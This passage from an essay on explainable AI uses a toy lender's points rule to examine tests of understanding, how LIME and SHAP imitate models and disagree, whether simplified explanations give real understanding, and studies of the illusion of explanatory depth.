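| Assessing | Judging when a result is wrong, unreasonable or too risky | The missed payment turns out to be the bank's own error. Should the refusal stand? | No, because it depends on a payment that she didn't miss |
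| Predicting | Saying what the system will do with a given input | Someone has an income of €30,000, two years at the address and one missed payment. What will the lender decide? | Approval, with exactly 5 points |
| Intervening | Working back from a desired result to a change that would produce it | The applicant's income won't rise. How can she get the loan? | Stay at her address for another year without missing a payment |
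| Explaining | Saying what caused a result, or how the parts of the system produce it | A neighbour with the same income, one missed payment and two years at the address got the loan. Why? | The extra year brought one more point and a penalty two points smaller |
| Designing | Specifying all the parts of a system that meets given requirements | Write a rule that predicts defaults as well as this one but is no harsher on recent movers. | A complete rule, with evidence from past loans that it meets both conditions |

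A decision-maker who can only recognize what a system's output means can still follow its advice. For example, an officer who knows that 4 means refusal can sign the refusal letters. Even this basic ability can fail when an explanation is a correlation matrix or an unlabelled heat map, which many laypeople can't read.

A person can be able to assess a system's decisions without being able to predict them, or vice versa. Anyone can see that an image system is wrong when it labels a person as a gorilla, without knowing what it will do with the next picture. An applicant could learn to predict the lender's decisions from hundreds of past cases without being able to judge whether any of them was reasonable. Predicting doesn't require much knowledge of how the system works, although such knowledge usually helps.

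Intervening is the reverse of predicting, because a person starts with the outcome she wants and looks for a way to reach it. Speith and colleagues count both changing the system's inputs and changing the system itself as intervening. The applicant can change an input by staying at her address. The lender's developers can change the system. If they cut the penalty to three points for everyone, she would score 6 and get the loan today. Explaining requires roughly as much knowledge as intervening, plus the ability to put it into words.

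Designing is so demanding that Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested it, although researchers have tested most of the other abilities. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, because the developers never specify how the finished network will work. So the people who built an opaque model may lack the ability to design it, which is the highest ability on the list.

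The list runs roughly from easier abilities to harder ones. A clerk might explain the arithmetic behind a refusal perfectly but know too little about lending to judge whether the address rule makes sense. An experienced officer might be able to judge the rule but not explain the arithmetic. It is unclear which of them understands the refusal better. We could use Wei's logic to rank them only after deciding how much each ability counts.

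Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) offer a simpler scheme in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*. They distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something, and each can be shallow or deep. In one example, a short program prints the song about 99 bottles. A student with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, while a student with deep comprehension may notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". The scheme fits a refused loan applicant well if an officer tells her to stay put for a year and apply again. She is enabled, because she knows how to get the loan, but she comprehends almost nothing about the refusal. The six abilities are more useful for writing a test, because you can base a question on each of them but not on "deep".

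### Rote answers and lucky guesses

People can pass such tests without understanding anything. An applicant could recite the lender's explanation from memory, or guess correctly when the only possible answers are approval and refusal. Speith and colleagues reply that reciting isn't really explaining and guessing isn't predicting, so the applicant only seems to have the ability. This reply would be only a matter of wording if nobody could tell the difference, but they suggest that an examiner can check by asking people to rephrase the explanation or make predictions about a range of new cases. They would also rule out asking people whether they feel that they understand.

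Asking more questions is an easy way to reduce the chance of passing by guessing. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, but only about a 0.6% chance of getting at least sixteen out of twenty right.

Partly correct theories are a bigger problem. A reader of the lender's letter might think that a missed payment always lowers the score by five points. For an applicant with one missed payment and at least two years at the address, her total will be two points too low. But she will predict the wrong decision only if the true score is at least 5 and below 7, as it is for the person with an income of €30,000 in the table above. A test built from randomly chosen past applications might contain hardly any such cases, and she would pass it while misunderstanding the rule. A good test needs questions that someone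 with a likely misunderstanding would get wrong, so its author has to know which mistakes people tend to make.

It is harder to say whether an ability counts as understanding when it depends on a calculator. If the lender put its exact scoring formula online, the applicant could predict any decision by typing in the numbers, and find a way to get the loan by trial and error. Speith and colleagues mention that people may hand over the mental work to a reliable explanation tool. De Regt would presumably say that the rule isn't intelligible to her, since she can't see its consequences without calculating. But if she only wants a loan, it hardly matters whether the ability is in her head or partly on the website. If she wants to argue that the rule is unfair, the calculator can't make that argument for her.

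A person may also understand something and fail the test because she lacks some other ability. An applicant who has just learned German may see exactly what the lender did wrong but be unable to write it down. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture understanding completely, but add that these other abilities are sometimes needed anyway, because a person may have to explain something to others to reach her goal. This is true, but the lender should write a better letter if the applicant doesn't understand the decision, whereas she needs a translator if she understands it and can't write the objection.

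### Whether abilities leave out grasping

Some philosophers think that understanding is a state of mind and that abilities are only signs of it. Erasmus and colleagues report that Michael Strevens takes grasping an explanation to be a psychological state, and that Kareem Khalifa takes it to be a cognitive state similar to scientific knowledge. Speith and colleagues allow that this view could be right. If it is, a test of abilities would be a fallible indicator of understanding, as a written exam is of what a student knows, but a regulator could still use it.

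In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart raises a different objection, that abilities are too easy to have to count as understanding. Someone with perfect eyesight can see more than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but doesn't understand more. Stuart argues that practical understanding consists of skills, which people learn through practice and use deliberately, as a radiologist does when looking for a tumour. On this account, genuine understanding is an achievement that deserves praise, so Stuart has to treat very easy cases, such as learning a new traffic sign, as a deviant kind of understanding.

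That may be the right view of science, but it would be a bad standard for a refusal letter. An ideal letter would let the applicant understand the decision effortlessly on first reading, and nobody would think she understood it less because of that. Stuart's distinction is more relevant to decision-makers. An officer who can tell when a score is misleading has probably learned to do so over many cases, and no document supplied with the system will replace that practice.

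Fleisher combines the two approaches. On his account, accepting an explanation and being able to use its causal information is enough for understanding. CK's case shows why acceptance might matter. What Dun & Bradstreet told her didn't fit the refusal, so she had reason to distrust it. Suppose the company had then sent her a clear points rule, and she had learned to use it perfectly but suspected it wasn't the real one. She would answer every question in the table correctly, but it would still be odd to say she understood why she couldn't get a phone contract. Tests of ability don't detect this doubt, and a company can't remove it by writing more clearly. She would need a way to check the explanation, such as the comparison scores the court's expert proposed.

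### Who chooses the ability

Speith and colleagues say that an explanation should produce whatever form of understanding its purpose requires, even if that doesn't involve the most demanding abilities. The applicant has to be able to assess the refusal if she wants to contest it, and to intervene if she wants a loan next year. The overseers in Article 14 of the AI Act need to recognize what an output means and assess when to override it, so testing whether they can predict scores would largely fail to measure the understanding they need.

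The legislation doesn't make these choices, so somebody else will have to. If companies choose, they have a strong incentive to pick the ability that is easiest to produce. The toy lender could show that 98% of its readers know that 4 is less than 5 and claim that its letters are understandable. It would be better for a regulator or standards body to choose, and it would have to start from the purpose of the right. The Court of Justice tied the GDPR explanation to contesting the decision, which points to assessing, and probably explaining, as the abilities to require. The regulator or standards body would also have to set a pass mark, because abilities come in degrees and no theory of understanding determines whether eight correct answers out of ten are enough.

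The purpose seems to determine what people need, so Maya Krishnan, who wants people to pursue fairness and similar goals directly, could ask why anyone should bother with understanding. Speith and colleagues admit in a footnote that their position may be closer to hers than it looks, but they give two reasons for keeping understanding as an intermediate step. Different purposes often require the same abilities, so it is efficient to study those abilities once. And even if a system is perfectly fair, people may need to find out that it is, which requires understanding something about it.

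Another reason to test what readers can do is that several steps separate a legal requirement from its purpose. Suppose a regulator ignored understanding and counted successful appeals against the lender. A low number might mean that the lender's decisions were sound, that applicants misread their letters, or that they understood the letters perfectly but had nowhere to complain. Testing whether readers can spot a bad refusal would distinguish misreading from the other two explanations. A driving test works in a similar way. Its purpose is to prevent accidents, and that determines what it covers, but the examiner assesses how people drive, not whether they later crash.

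The abilities approach therefore supports the testing claim, but only once a regulator has decided who should be able to do what, and how reliably. The regulator can then use the approach to choose what sort of questions to set and which shortcuts to guard against. A lender that tested its standard letter on ordinary readers could report how many of them identified the bad refusals. But the approach doesn't supply that decision, so a court that had only the word "meaningful" and the list of six abilities would still not know what to demand.

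The claim about definition has less support. Speith and colleagues say they aren't defining understanding, and Fleisher offers only a sufficient condition for it, which leaves room for people to understand in other ways. Still, "able to be understood" is much clearer when it comes with examples of what a person who understands can do, and a statute could name the abilities it requires without settling whether they amount to understanding.

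## Whether a simplified explanation can give real understanding

A post-hoc explanation of a large neural network usually comes from a simpler model that imitates the network and will be partly false. A loan applicant could learn the simpler model well enough to pass most tests of ability, and it would still be unclear whether she understood the lender's decision.

### How LIME explains a decision

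One of the most influential programs for making simplified imitations of a model is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME submits inputs to the model and reads the outputs, without examining the model's internals.

Suppose the toy lender keeps its points rule secret but lets LIME submit files and read the scores. To explain the refusal of the applicant with €40,000, one year at her address and one missed payment, LIME takes four steps.

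1. It makes up many files by changing hers, for example by raising the income or deleting the missed payment.
2. It submits each file to the lender's system and records the score.
3. It gives each file a weight, which is larger the more the file resembles hers.
4. It fits a simple model, here a weighted sum of the three inputs, that reproduces the scores as closely as possible, above all for the files with large weights.

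If all the made-up files have under two years at the address, the best fit is 2 points per €10,000 of income, 1 point per year at the address and -5 points per missed payment. Multiplying these weights by the applicant's own figures gives feature attributions of +8, +1 and -5.

| Income | Years at address | Missed payments | Lender's score | LIME copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
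| €45,000 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| €40,000 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| €30,000 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| €50,000 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The copy is exact for everyone who has lived at their address for under two years. It goes wrong for people who have lived there longer and have missed payments. For the person in the last row, the copy gives 10 + 3 - 10 = 3, a refusal, while the lender gives 10 + 3 - 6 = 7 and approves the loan. LIME would build a new copy to explain that person's decision, so this error does not affect the explanation given to the refused applicant. But if a friend of the applicant has the figures in the last row, reads the applicant's letter, does the sum and decides not to apply, the friend misses a loan that the lender would have approved.

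In general, LIME looks for the simple model that minimises a sum of two quantities:

ξ(x) = the g in G with the smallest L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, x is the applicant's file and g is any model from a permitted family G of simple ones. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is, so LIME can select a less faithful copy if the gain in simplicity is large enough. In their text experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of words an explanation could use. Capping the loan explanation at two inputs would probably remove the address, which contributes least to the applicant's score, and she would then have no indication that waiting might help.

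To calculate L, LIME squares the gap between the two scores for each made-up file, multiplies it by the file's weight πₓ, and adds up the results. The weight is exp(-D²/σ²), where D is the file's distance from hers and σ is a width that someone has to choose. If a version of her file with two years at the address gets 7 from the lender and 5 from the copy, the squared gap is 4. At a distance of σ, the file has a weight of 0.37 and adds about 1.5 to L. At twice that distance it adds only 0.07, so the error hardly affects the fit.

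A lot therefore depends on σ. A wide setting mixes files from both sides of the two-year line. Given her income and missed payment, the score is 3 with no years at the address, 4 with one and 7 with two. The straight line that best fits these scores rises by 2 points a year, but no single year is worth 2 points to her, because the second is worth 3 and every other year is worth 1. A very narrow setting is also risky, since Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that LIME's copy can degenerate as σ approaches zero.

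### Shapley values

SHAP, the main alternative, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and divides up the difference between the applicant's result and a reference result. The reference is usually an average over many people, but for simplicity this example uses one person. Someone with €30,000, three years at the address and no missed payments scores 9. The refused applicant scores 4, so SHAP has -5 points to divide.

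The method replaces the reference person's figures with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. Her income always adds 2 points. Her shorter residence lowers the score by 2 points if it is entered before the missed payment and by 4 if it is entered after, because it then also raises the penalty for the missed payment. The missed payment lowers the score by 3 points if it is entered before her shorter residence and by 5 if it is entered after. Averaging over every possible order gives +2 for income, -3 for length of residence and -4 for the missed payment.

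An exact calculation requires every combination of inputs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) tried all 128 combinations for models with seven inputs. Models with twenty inputs have over a million combinations, so the paper used a sample of 3,000 for those.

LIME counts the applicant's one year at her address as one point in her favour, and SHAP counts it as three points against her. Both calculations are correct, because LIME compares her one year with no years at all, whereas SHAP compares it with a longer stay.

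### The rationalization objection

Critics compare post-hoc explanations to rationalization, in which people decide for one reason and afterwards offer another. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the programs that produce these explanations "insincere-by-design" and think this often makes them of very little value to legislators. Fleisher, who defends the programs, reconstructs the objection as an argument from two defects: a program computes something different from the model it imitates, and it sometimes gives different answers. On this argument, an explanation with both defects probably can't give anyone a significant degree of understanding, so post-hoc explanations don't.

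Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations that imitate a black box model with a simpler one "must be wrong". If the imitation matched the model perfectly, a lender could use the imitation instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and someone who can't tell which ones has reason to doubt her own explanation.

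The argument about perfect imitations proves less than it seems to. LIME's copy of the points rule could not replace the rule, but it is completely accurate for the refused applicant and everyone else who has moved recently. The 90% argument is harder to answer because it depends on what the reader knows about her own case.

Rudin also points out that a model built to imitate another can give the same answers for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of the COMPAS risk scores that American courts use. This model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could have matched the scores fairly well whether or not COMPAS used race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

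Rudin concludes that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error.

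Rudin admits that interpretable models take more skill to build, and that it is hard to make money from a model anyone can copy onto an index card. The case for these models is strongest with tables of meaningful facts, such as loan files and criminal records. It is weaker with images and text, although Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what to do if post-hoc explanations don't work and interpretable models don't scale far enough.

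### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher accepts that the imitation works differently from the model and sometimes gives different outputs, but denies that this rules out understanding. Scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

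Fleisher treats certain benefits as signs, though not proof, that a falsehood is an idealization rather than a mistake. The falsehood may make a model simple enough for people to use. It may mark a factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, as the gas law does when it sets the forces between molecules to zero. Or it may remove real influences so that the interesting one stands out, as in the bat model. LIME's copies offer all of these benefits because they are short sums, set minor inputs to zero, and ignore large changes to a file to focus on small ones that a person might make.

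Ribeiro and colleagues give a good example of a simplified explanation that gave real understanding. They trained a program to sort messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% right on messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME's list of weighted words was nothing like the program's own calculation, but anyone who read it learned the true and important fact that the program would do badly on messages from elsewhere.

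### Does understanding have to be true?

This dispute stems from a debate about factivity, the condition that someone understands a thing only if what she grasps about it is true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks idealizations cast doubt on this condition. Others keep it and treat idealizations as a way to reach truths that would otherwise be hard to grasp. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) give falsehoods even less credit, arguing in *Idealizations and Understanding* that an idealization's false parts are merely convenient and only its approximately true parts are valuable for understanding.

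Their main example is the gas law. A physicist who refuses to pretend that molecules don't interact can use a longer equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + ...

N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for triplets, and so on. In a hot, thin gas, the volume V is so large that the extra terms almost vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. The physicist has then learned everything she could have learned from the shortcut, including that the interactions hardly matter. If the terms had not vanished, people using the shortcut would have wrongly concluded that the interactions hardly matter.

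We can write the lender's rule in the same way, as LIME's copy plus a correction of 2 points per missed payment for anyone with at least two years at their address. The correction is zero for the refused applicant, so the copy gives her present score exactly. For the friend with €50,000 it is 4 points, enough to turn a refusal into an approval. The correction appears all at once on the second anniversary of a move, whereas the terms in the gas equation fade gradually. Nobody can write out the correction for a neural network, so we can't use this method there to separate the true parts of an imitation from the false ones.

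A regulator may not need to settle the debate, because many idealizations become true once someone states where they hold. For example, if "The lender deducts five points for each missed payment" is false, adding "if you have lived at your address for under two years" can make it true while keeping it easy to read. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a related position, "bounded factivity", which holds that approximate explanations can provide understanding if they are presented as approximate and researchers validate them.

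### Sullivan's tests

Some idealizations do harm. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that saved computing time by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

Fleisher argues that explanation methods aim at the right kind of idealization, but Sullivan asks whether they achieve it. An evaluator should ask what the explanation is for, whether the type of idealization suits that purpose, whether the method passes a test for that idealization, and whether the explanation's recipients know its limits. A method can fail, and its explanations can mislead people, even if nobody intended it. Companies that do intend to mislead are mainly a problem for auditors. Sullivan suggests three possible tests for methods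 that, like LIME, try to isolate the factors that made a difference.

| Test | What it requires | LIME's copy of the points rule |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The imitation and the model give the same output for every input | Fails, because of people with missed payments who have been at their address for two years or more |
| Elimination | The decision stays the same without the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant | Passes if it lists all three inputs. A version that drops the address is doubtful, because changing one year to two would get the applicant the loan |
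| Probability | One of the other tests succeeds more often than a chosen threshold | Depends on the threshold and on how many long-term residents with missed payments apply |

In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried out the elimination test. LIME and SHAP therefore probably distort some factors that do make a difference. All of this concerns how well the imitation matches the model, not whether the model is right about the world.

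Counterfactual explanations can also mislead, even though they come from the model itself, because somebody has to choose one counterfactual out of many. A lender that picks the change an applicant can most easily make may hide the main reason for refusing the loan.

### Readers who don't know where it fails

Fleisher's comparison with science is weakest on what the reader knows. According to Sullivan, the gas law succeeds mainly because its users generally know enough physics to see where the idealizations are. Most applicants have no comparable knowledge of a lender's model. Fleisher also says that idealizations mark factors as unimportant by being so blatantly false that any competent user notices. Nobody believes that a population of bats is infinite, but "a missed payment costs five points" looks like a fact, and so does a bar chart with no bar for the address.

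Fleisher could answer that students learn from the gas law long before they find out where it fails. They do, but their teachers know its limits and can set exercises that stay within them. The toy lender also knows the limits of its simplified explanation, because it knows its own rule. A lender with a neural network would have to discover those limits by experiment before it could warn anyone about them.

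LIME's focus on small changes doesn't solve the problem. Staying at the same address for another year is about as small a change as an applicant can make, yet it can move her past the point where the simplified model stops matching the original.

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) think the output of these methods can contribute to genuine scientific understanding, but only when it is suitably embedded in research and researchers can test it. A biologist who distrusts an explanation can design another experiment. The applicant can't run a similar test because she has only one letter and no access to the lender's system.

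### Two methods, two answers

Fleisher concedes that in many current uses these methods may not produce well-supported models, partly because they give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna and colleagues measured how often this happens. One measure is the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one counts only shared inputs that have the same rank. For the refused applicant, LIME ranks income first and the missed payment second, while SHAP ranks the missed payment first and the address second. The two explanations score 50% on the first measure and 0% on the stricter one.

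Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. Agreement was higher on images, at least between LIME and a version of SHAP, which shared about 95% of the regions they ranked as most important.

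Researchers have found similar conflicts in credit data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which used a standard set of German loan records, LIME shared only six of its top ten inputs with the SHAP methods.

Even with a single explanation method, the reasons given can depend on the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, and in 76.8% of the comparisons at least one of the three most important inputs was different. Explanations should differ if the models do, so this isn't a fault in them. But when several models would all have refused an applicant, the reasons she gets may depend on which one the lender happened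 to choose.

Data scientists have no agreed way to deal with these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues found that of the 14 people who reported such disagreements at work, 12 either relied on a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them. Some chose the method with the more recent paper. The problem may be worst where people most need explanations, since the disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple model. A blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), notes that SHAP is provably right for simple additive models but gives no meaningful reduction of very complex ones.

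Fleisher answers that the research is young and that disagreement gives no reason in principle to abandon it. In the abstract for a later Central New York Humanities Corridor talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, Fleisher adds that treating explanations as idealized models can "partially alleviate" the problem. Another abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, suggests that this can help because different idealizations suit different audiences, which should guide the choice of method.

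Fleisher's answer works for the toy loan. The +1 and the -3 for the applicant's address are answers to different questions, and she could use both if someone told her which was which. His answer doesn't help when explanations differ by chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that some changes in how researchers coded the numbers affected LIME's results no more than rerunning it did, although the top-ranked inputs stayed the same. Fleisher's answer also doesn't stop a lender from trying six methods and sending the applicant whichever result looks best.

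### What a rule could demand

The paper *Explainable AI Policy* calls for distinguishing post-hoc explanations from models that are explainable from the start, especially in high-risk uses. An organisation that relies on a post-hoc explanation should at least have to tell people so.

A stated range of validity would be more useful, but it has to be in terms that readers can check against their own lives, which a value of σ is not. The lender in the toy example could write that its explanation holds for people who have lived at their address for under two years, and the friend with €50,000 would see that the letter didn't apply.

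The organisation should also have to test the range. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate how faithful its copy is and that developers can show users the estimate, but an average can hide a group of cases that the copy always gets wrong. If 20 applicants in 1,000 fall into such a group, the copy can still agree with the lender 98% of the time. The test should therefore include plenty of cases near the edge of the range. It should also change the inputs that the explanation leaves out, to see whether the decision stays the same.

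A rule could make lenders fix the method and the reference group before they decide any cases, so that they can't choose whichever gives a flattering result. If other respectable methods still disagree, *XALIGN* (2026), which used credit data, recommends showing the disagreement as uncertainty instead of forcing a single explanation. This would suit a regulator better than an applicant. Sullivan likewise thinks that using several methods may be practical only for engineers and auditors, because conflicting explanations can confuse everyone else.

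Rudin proposes two rules that would apply before anyone writes an explanation. The first would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second, weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce because the regulator wouldn't have to prove that a better alternative exists, and it would still require organisations to try to build an interpretable model.

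Even so, some opaque models may have no usable explanation. A lender might be unable to find a range of cases that an applicant could recognise and in which its imitation of the model is accurate. It would then struggle to give the true and intelligible explanation that the Court of Justice requires.

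## The gap between feeling that one understands and understanding

Readers can misjudge how much they have learned from an explanation, even when it is true and clearly written. This is a problem for any rule about understanding, because the easiest way to find out whether people understand something is to ask them.

### Zippers, crossbows and snow

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7 and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation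 and rated themselves again. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used a crossbow to show what ratings of 1, 4 and 7 mean.

The second ratings were lower. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. If the same is true of loans, the refused applicant may judge fairly well whether she knows what to do next, which is a procedure, but misjudge whether she understands why the lender refused her. She may also confuse the two. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair a phone with it, not to hear about radio waves. An applicant who knows that waiting a year will get her the loan could easily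 feel that she understands the lender's rule.

The ratings do fall, but modestly. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Each participant rated six items, and most then explained one of them and rated all six again. In the last two experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

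| Average rating, before and after | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item they explained | 3.99, then 3.60 | 3.47, then 3.11 | 4.07, then 3.86 |
| The items they didn't explain | 3.99, then 3.45 | 3.47, then 3.03 | 4.01, then 3.59 |
| All items, for people who copied text | No such group | 3.56, then 3.37 | 4.10, then 3.95 |

Part of the fall therefore comes from rating the same thing twice. In the middle row, people who had tried to explain a zipper also became less sure that they understood how snow forms. So someone who lowers her rating may only have become more modest in general, without finding a gap in her knowledge of that particular thing.

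Wilson mentions another possible cause, regression to the mean: people who happen to give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. But this would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it shouldn't reduce the average on its own. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people in total. They also tested whether power makes it worse, which would be a concern with loan officers, but power had only a small effect.

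Researchers have to compare people's ratings of their own understanding with their answers to questions, because a change in ratings alone doesn't show how much people know. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports an international survey in which over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick out the correct definition and explanation. A similar share said they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63% chose correctly, so the size of the gap depends a lot on the subject.

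### Sixteen loan requests

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a made-up lending website. Each saw a table of 16 loan requests, with a prediction of how likely each borrower was to miss an instalment. The predictions came from a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. This one had 100 trees and used seven facts about each borrower.

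The explanations were feature attributions from SHAP. A red cell in the table marked a fact that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and a blue cell marked one that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also call up new requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, did the study over video with a moderator. Another 107, nearly all with a degree, did it online alone. Most had little practical knowledge of AI. They rated their understanding after each stage. A rating of 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, a 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more, and a 7 meant they knew how much each value mattered and how the values interacted.

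| Average rating after... | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five risk bands the model would put a borrower in, and two asked for the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the other group 2.66, while guessing would have averaged 1.86. The moderated group's score was about a sixth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Their wrong answers were often close, though, and across all the questions they were off by about one band on average.

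The people who worked alone spent less than half as long exploring the explanations (3.8 minutes against 9.8). They made larger errors on the test but were more confident in their answers. Neither writing an explanation nor taking the test lowered their self-ratings much, but 72 of the 107 lowered them after seeing their results. This suggests that people can fail a test of understanding without noticing until they see the answers.

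SHAP may still have taught these people something. Everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so the study can't show how much they helped. Someone who gave herself a 4 was claiming only to know which facts mattered most, and she could be right about that and still put borrowers in the wrong bands. But after seeing their results, the participants decided that they had rated themselves too highly.

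Six participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, until he found a borrower who contradicted this. Some assumed that having more dependents would always move the risk in the same direction. Chromik and colleagues suspect that people who can name the parts of a system and see what each part does in a few cases come to believe they understand the whole. The toy lender's "income +8, address +1, missed payment -5" could lead people to make the same mistake, because it names every part of the rule.

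Experts can also think they understand an explanation when they don't. Chromik and colleagues report that the data scientists and machine learning engineers studied by Kaur and colleagues in 2020 took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. The charts seemed to encourage quick judgments where careful analysis was needed. In Collaris and colleagues' 2018 case study of fraud detection, users didn't question the explanations of individual cases even when the researchers provoked them to. These findings cast doubt on the idea that a lender can rely on its own specialists to catch bad explanations before customers see them.

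### Borrowed knowledge

A table of coloured cells isn't designed to persuade. A lender could instead have a language model write its letters and answer the applicant's questions until she is satisfied, but this would probably widen the gap between how well she feels she understands and how well she does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system for their own knowledge, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier.

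Wilson describes a 2016 experiment in which Sloman and Rabb told people about invented phenomena. People rated their own understanding higher when they were also told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the information was easily accessible, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. A refusal letter that mentions the lender's expert data science team might have the same effect.

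Doing well with help is also different from understanding. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* cites 2025 research by Bastani and colleagues in which people who had used unrestricted AI assistance performed worse when they later had to work unaided.

### Four ways to measure understanding

Researchers mostly measure understanding in four ways. In self-report, people say how well they understand. In forward simulation, they predict what the model will do with a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case and its result and say what would have happened if something had been different. In fault finding, they look for an error in a system or decision that may contain one. For the toy lender, the questions might look like this.

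| Measure | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand the lender's decisions? | None |
| Forward simulation | A man has an income of €50,000, one year at his address and two missed payments. What will the lender decide? | Refusal, with 10 + 1 - 10 = 1 point |
| Counterfactual simulation | What if he had been there for two years? | Approval, with 10 + 2 - 6 = 6 points |
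| Fault finding | A woman has an income of €30,000, six years at her address and one missed payment. She renewed her lease last month, the lender's file now shows zero years, and the lender refused her. Is anything wrong? | Yes. She has 6 + 0 - 5 = 1 point and should have 6 + 6 - 3 = 9 |

Someone who thinks that every missed payment costs five points will correctly predict the man's refusal and his exact score. She will get the counterfactual wrong, because she expects him to have 2 points after another year. A clerk who knows the whole rule by heart will get both right, but if the clerk takes the zero in the woman's file as given, her refusal follows from the rule and nothing seems wrong. A neighbour who has never heard of the points might notice immediately that renewing a lease isn't moving house, but would have to guess at the other two questions. All three might rate their own understanding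 5 out of 7.

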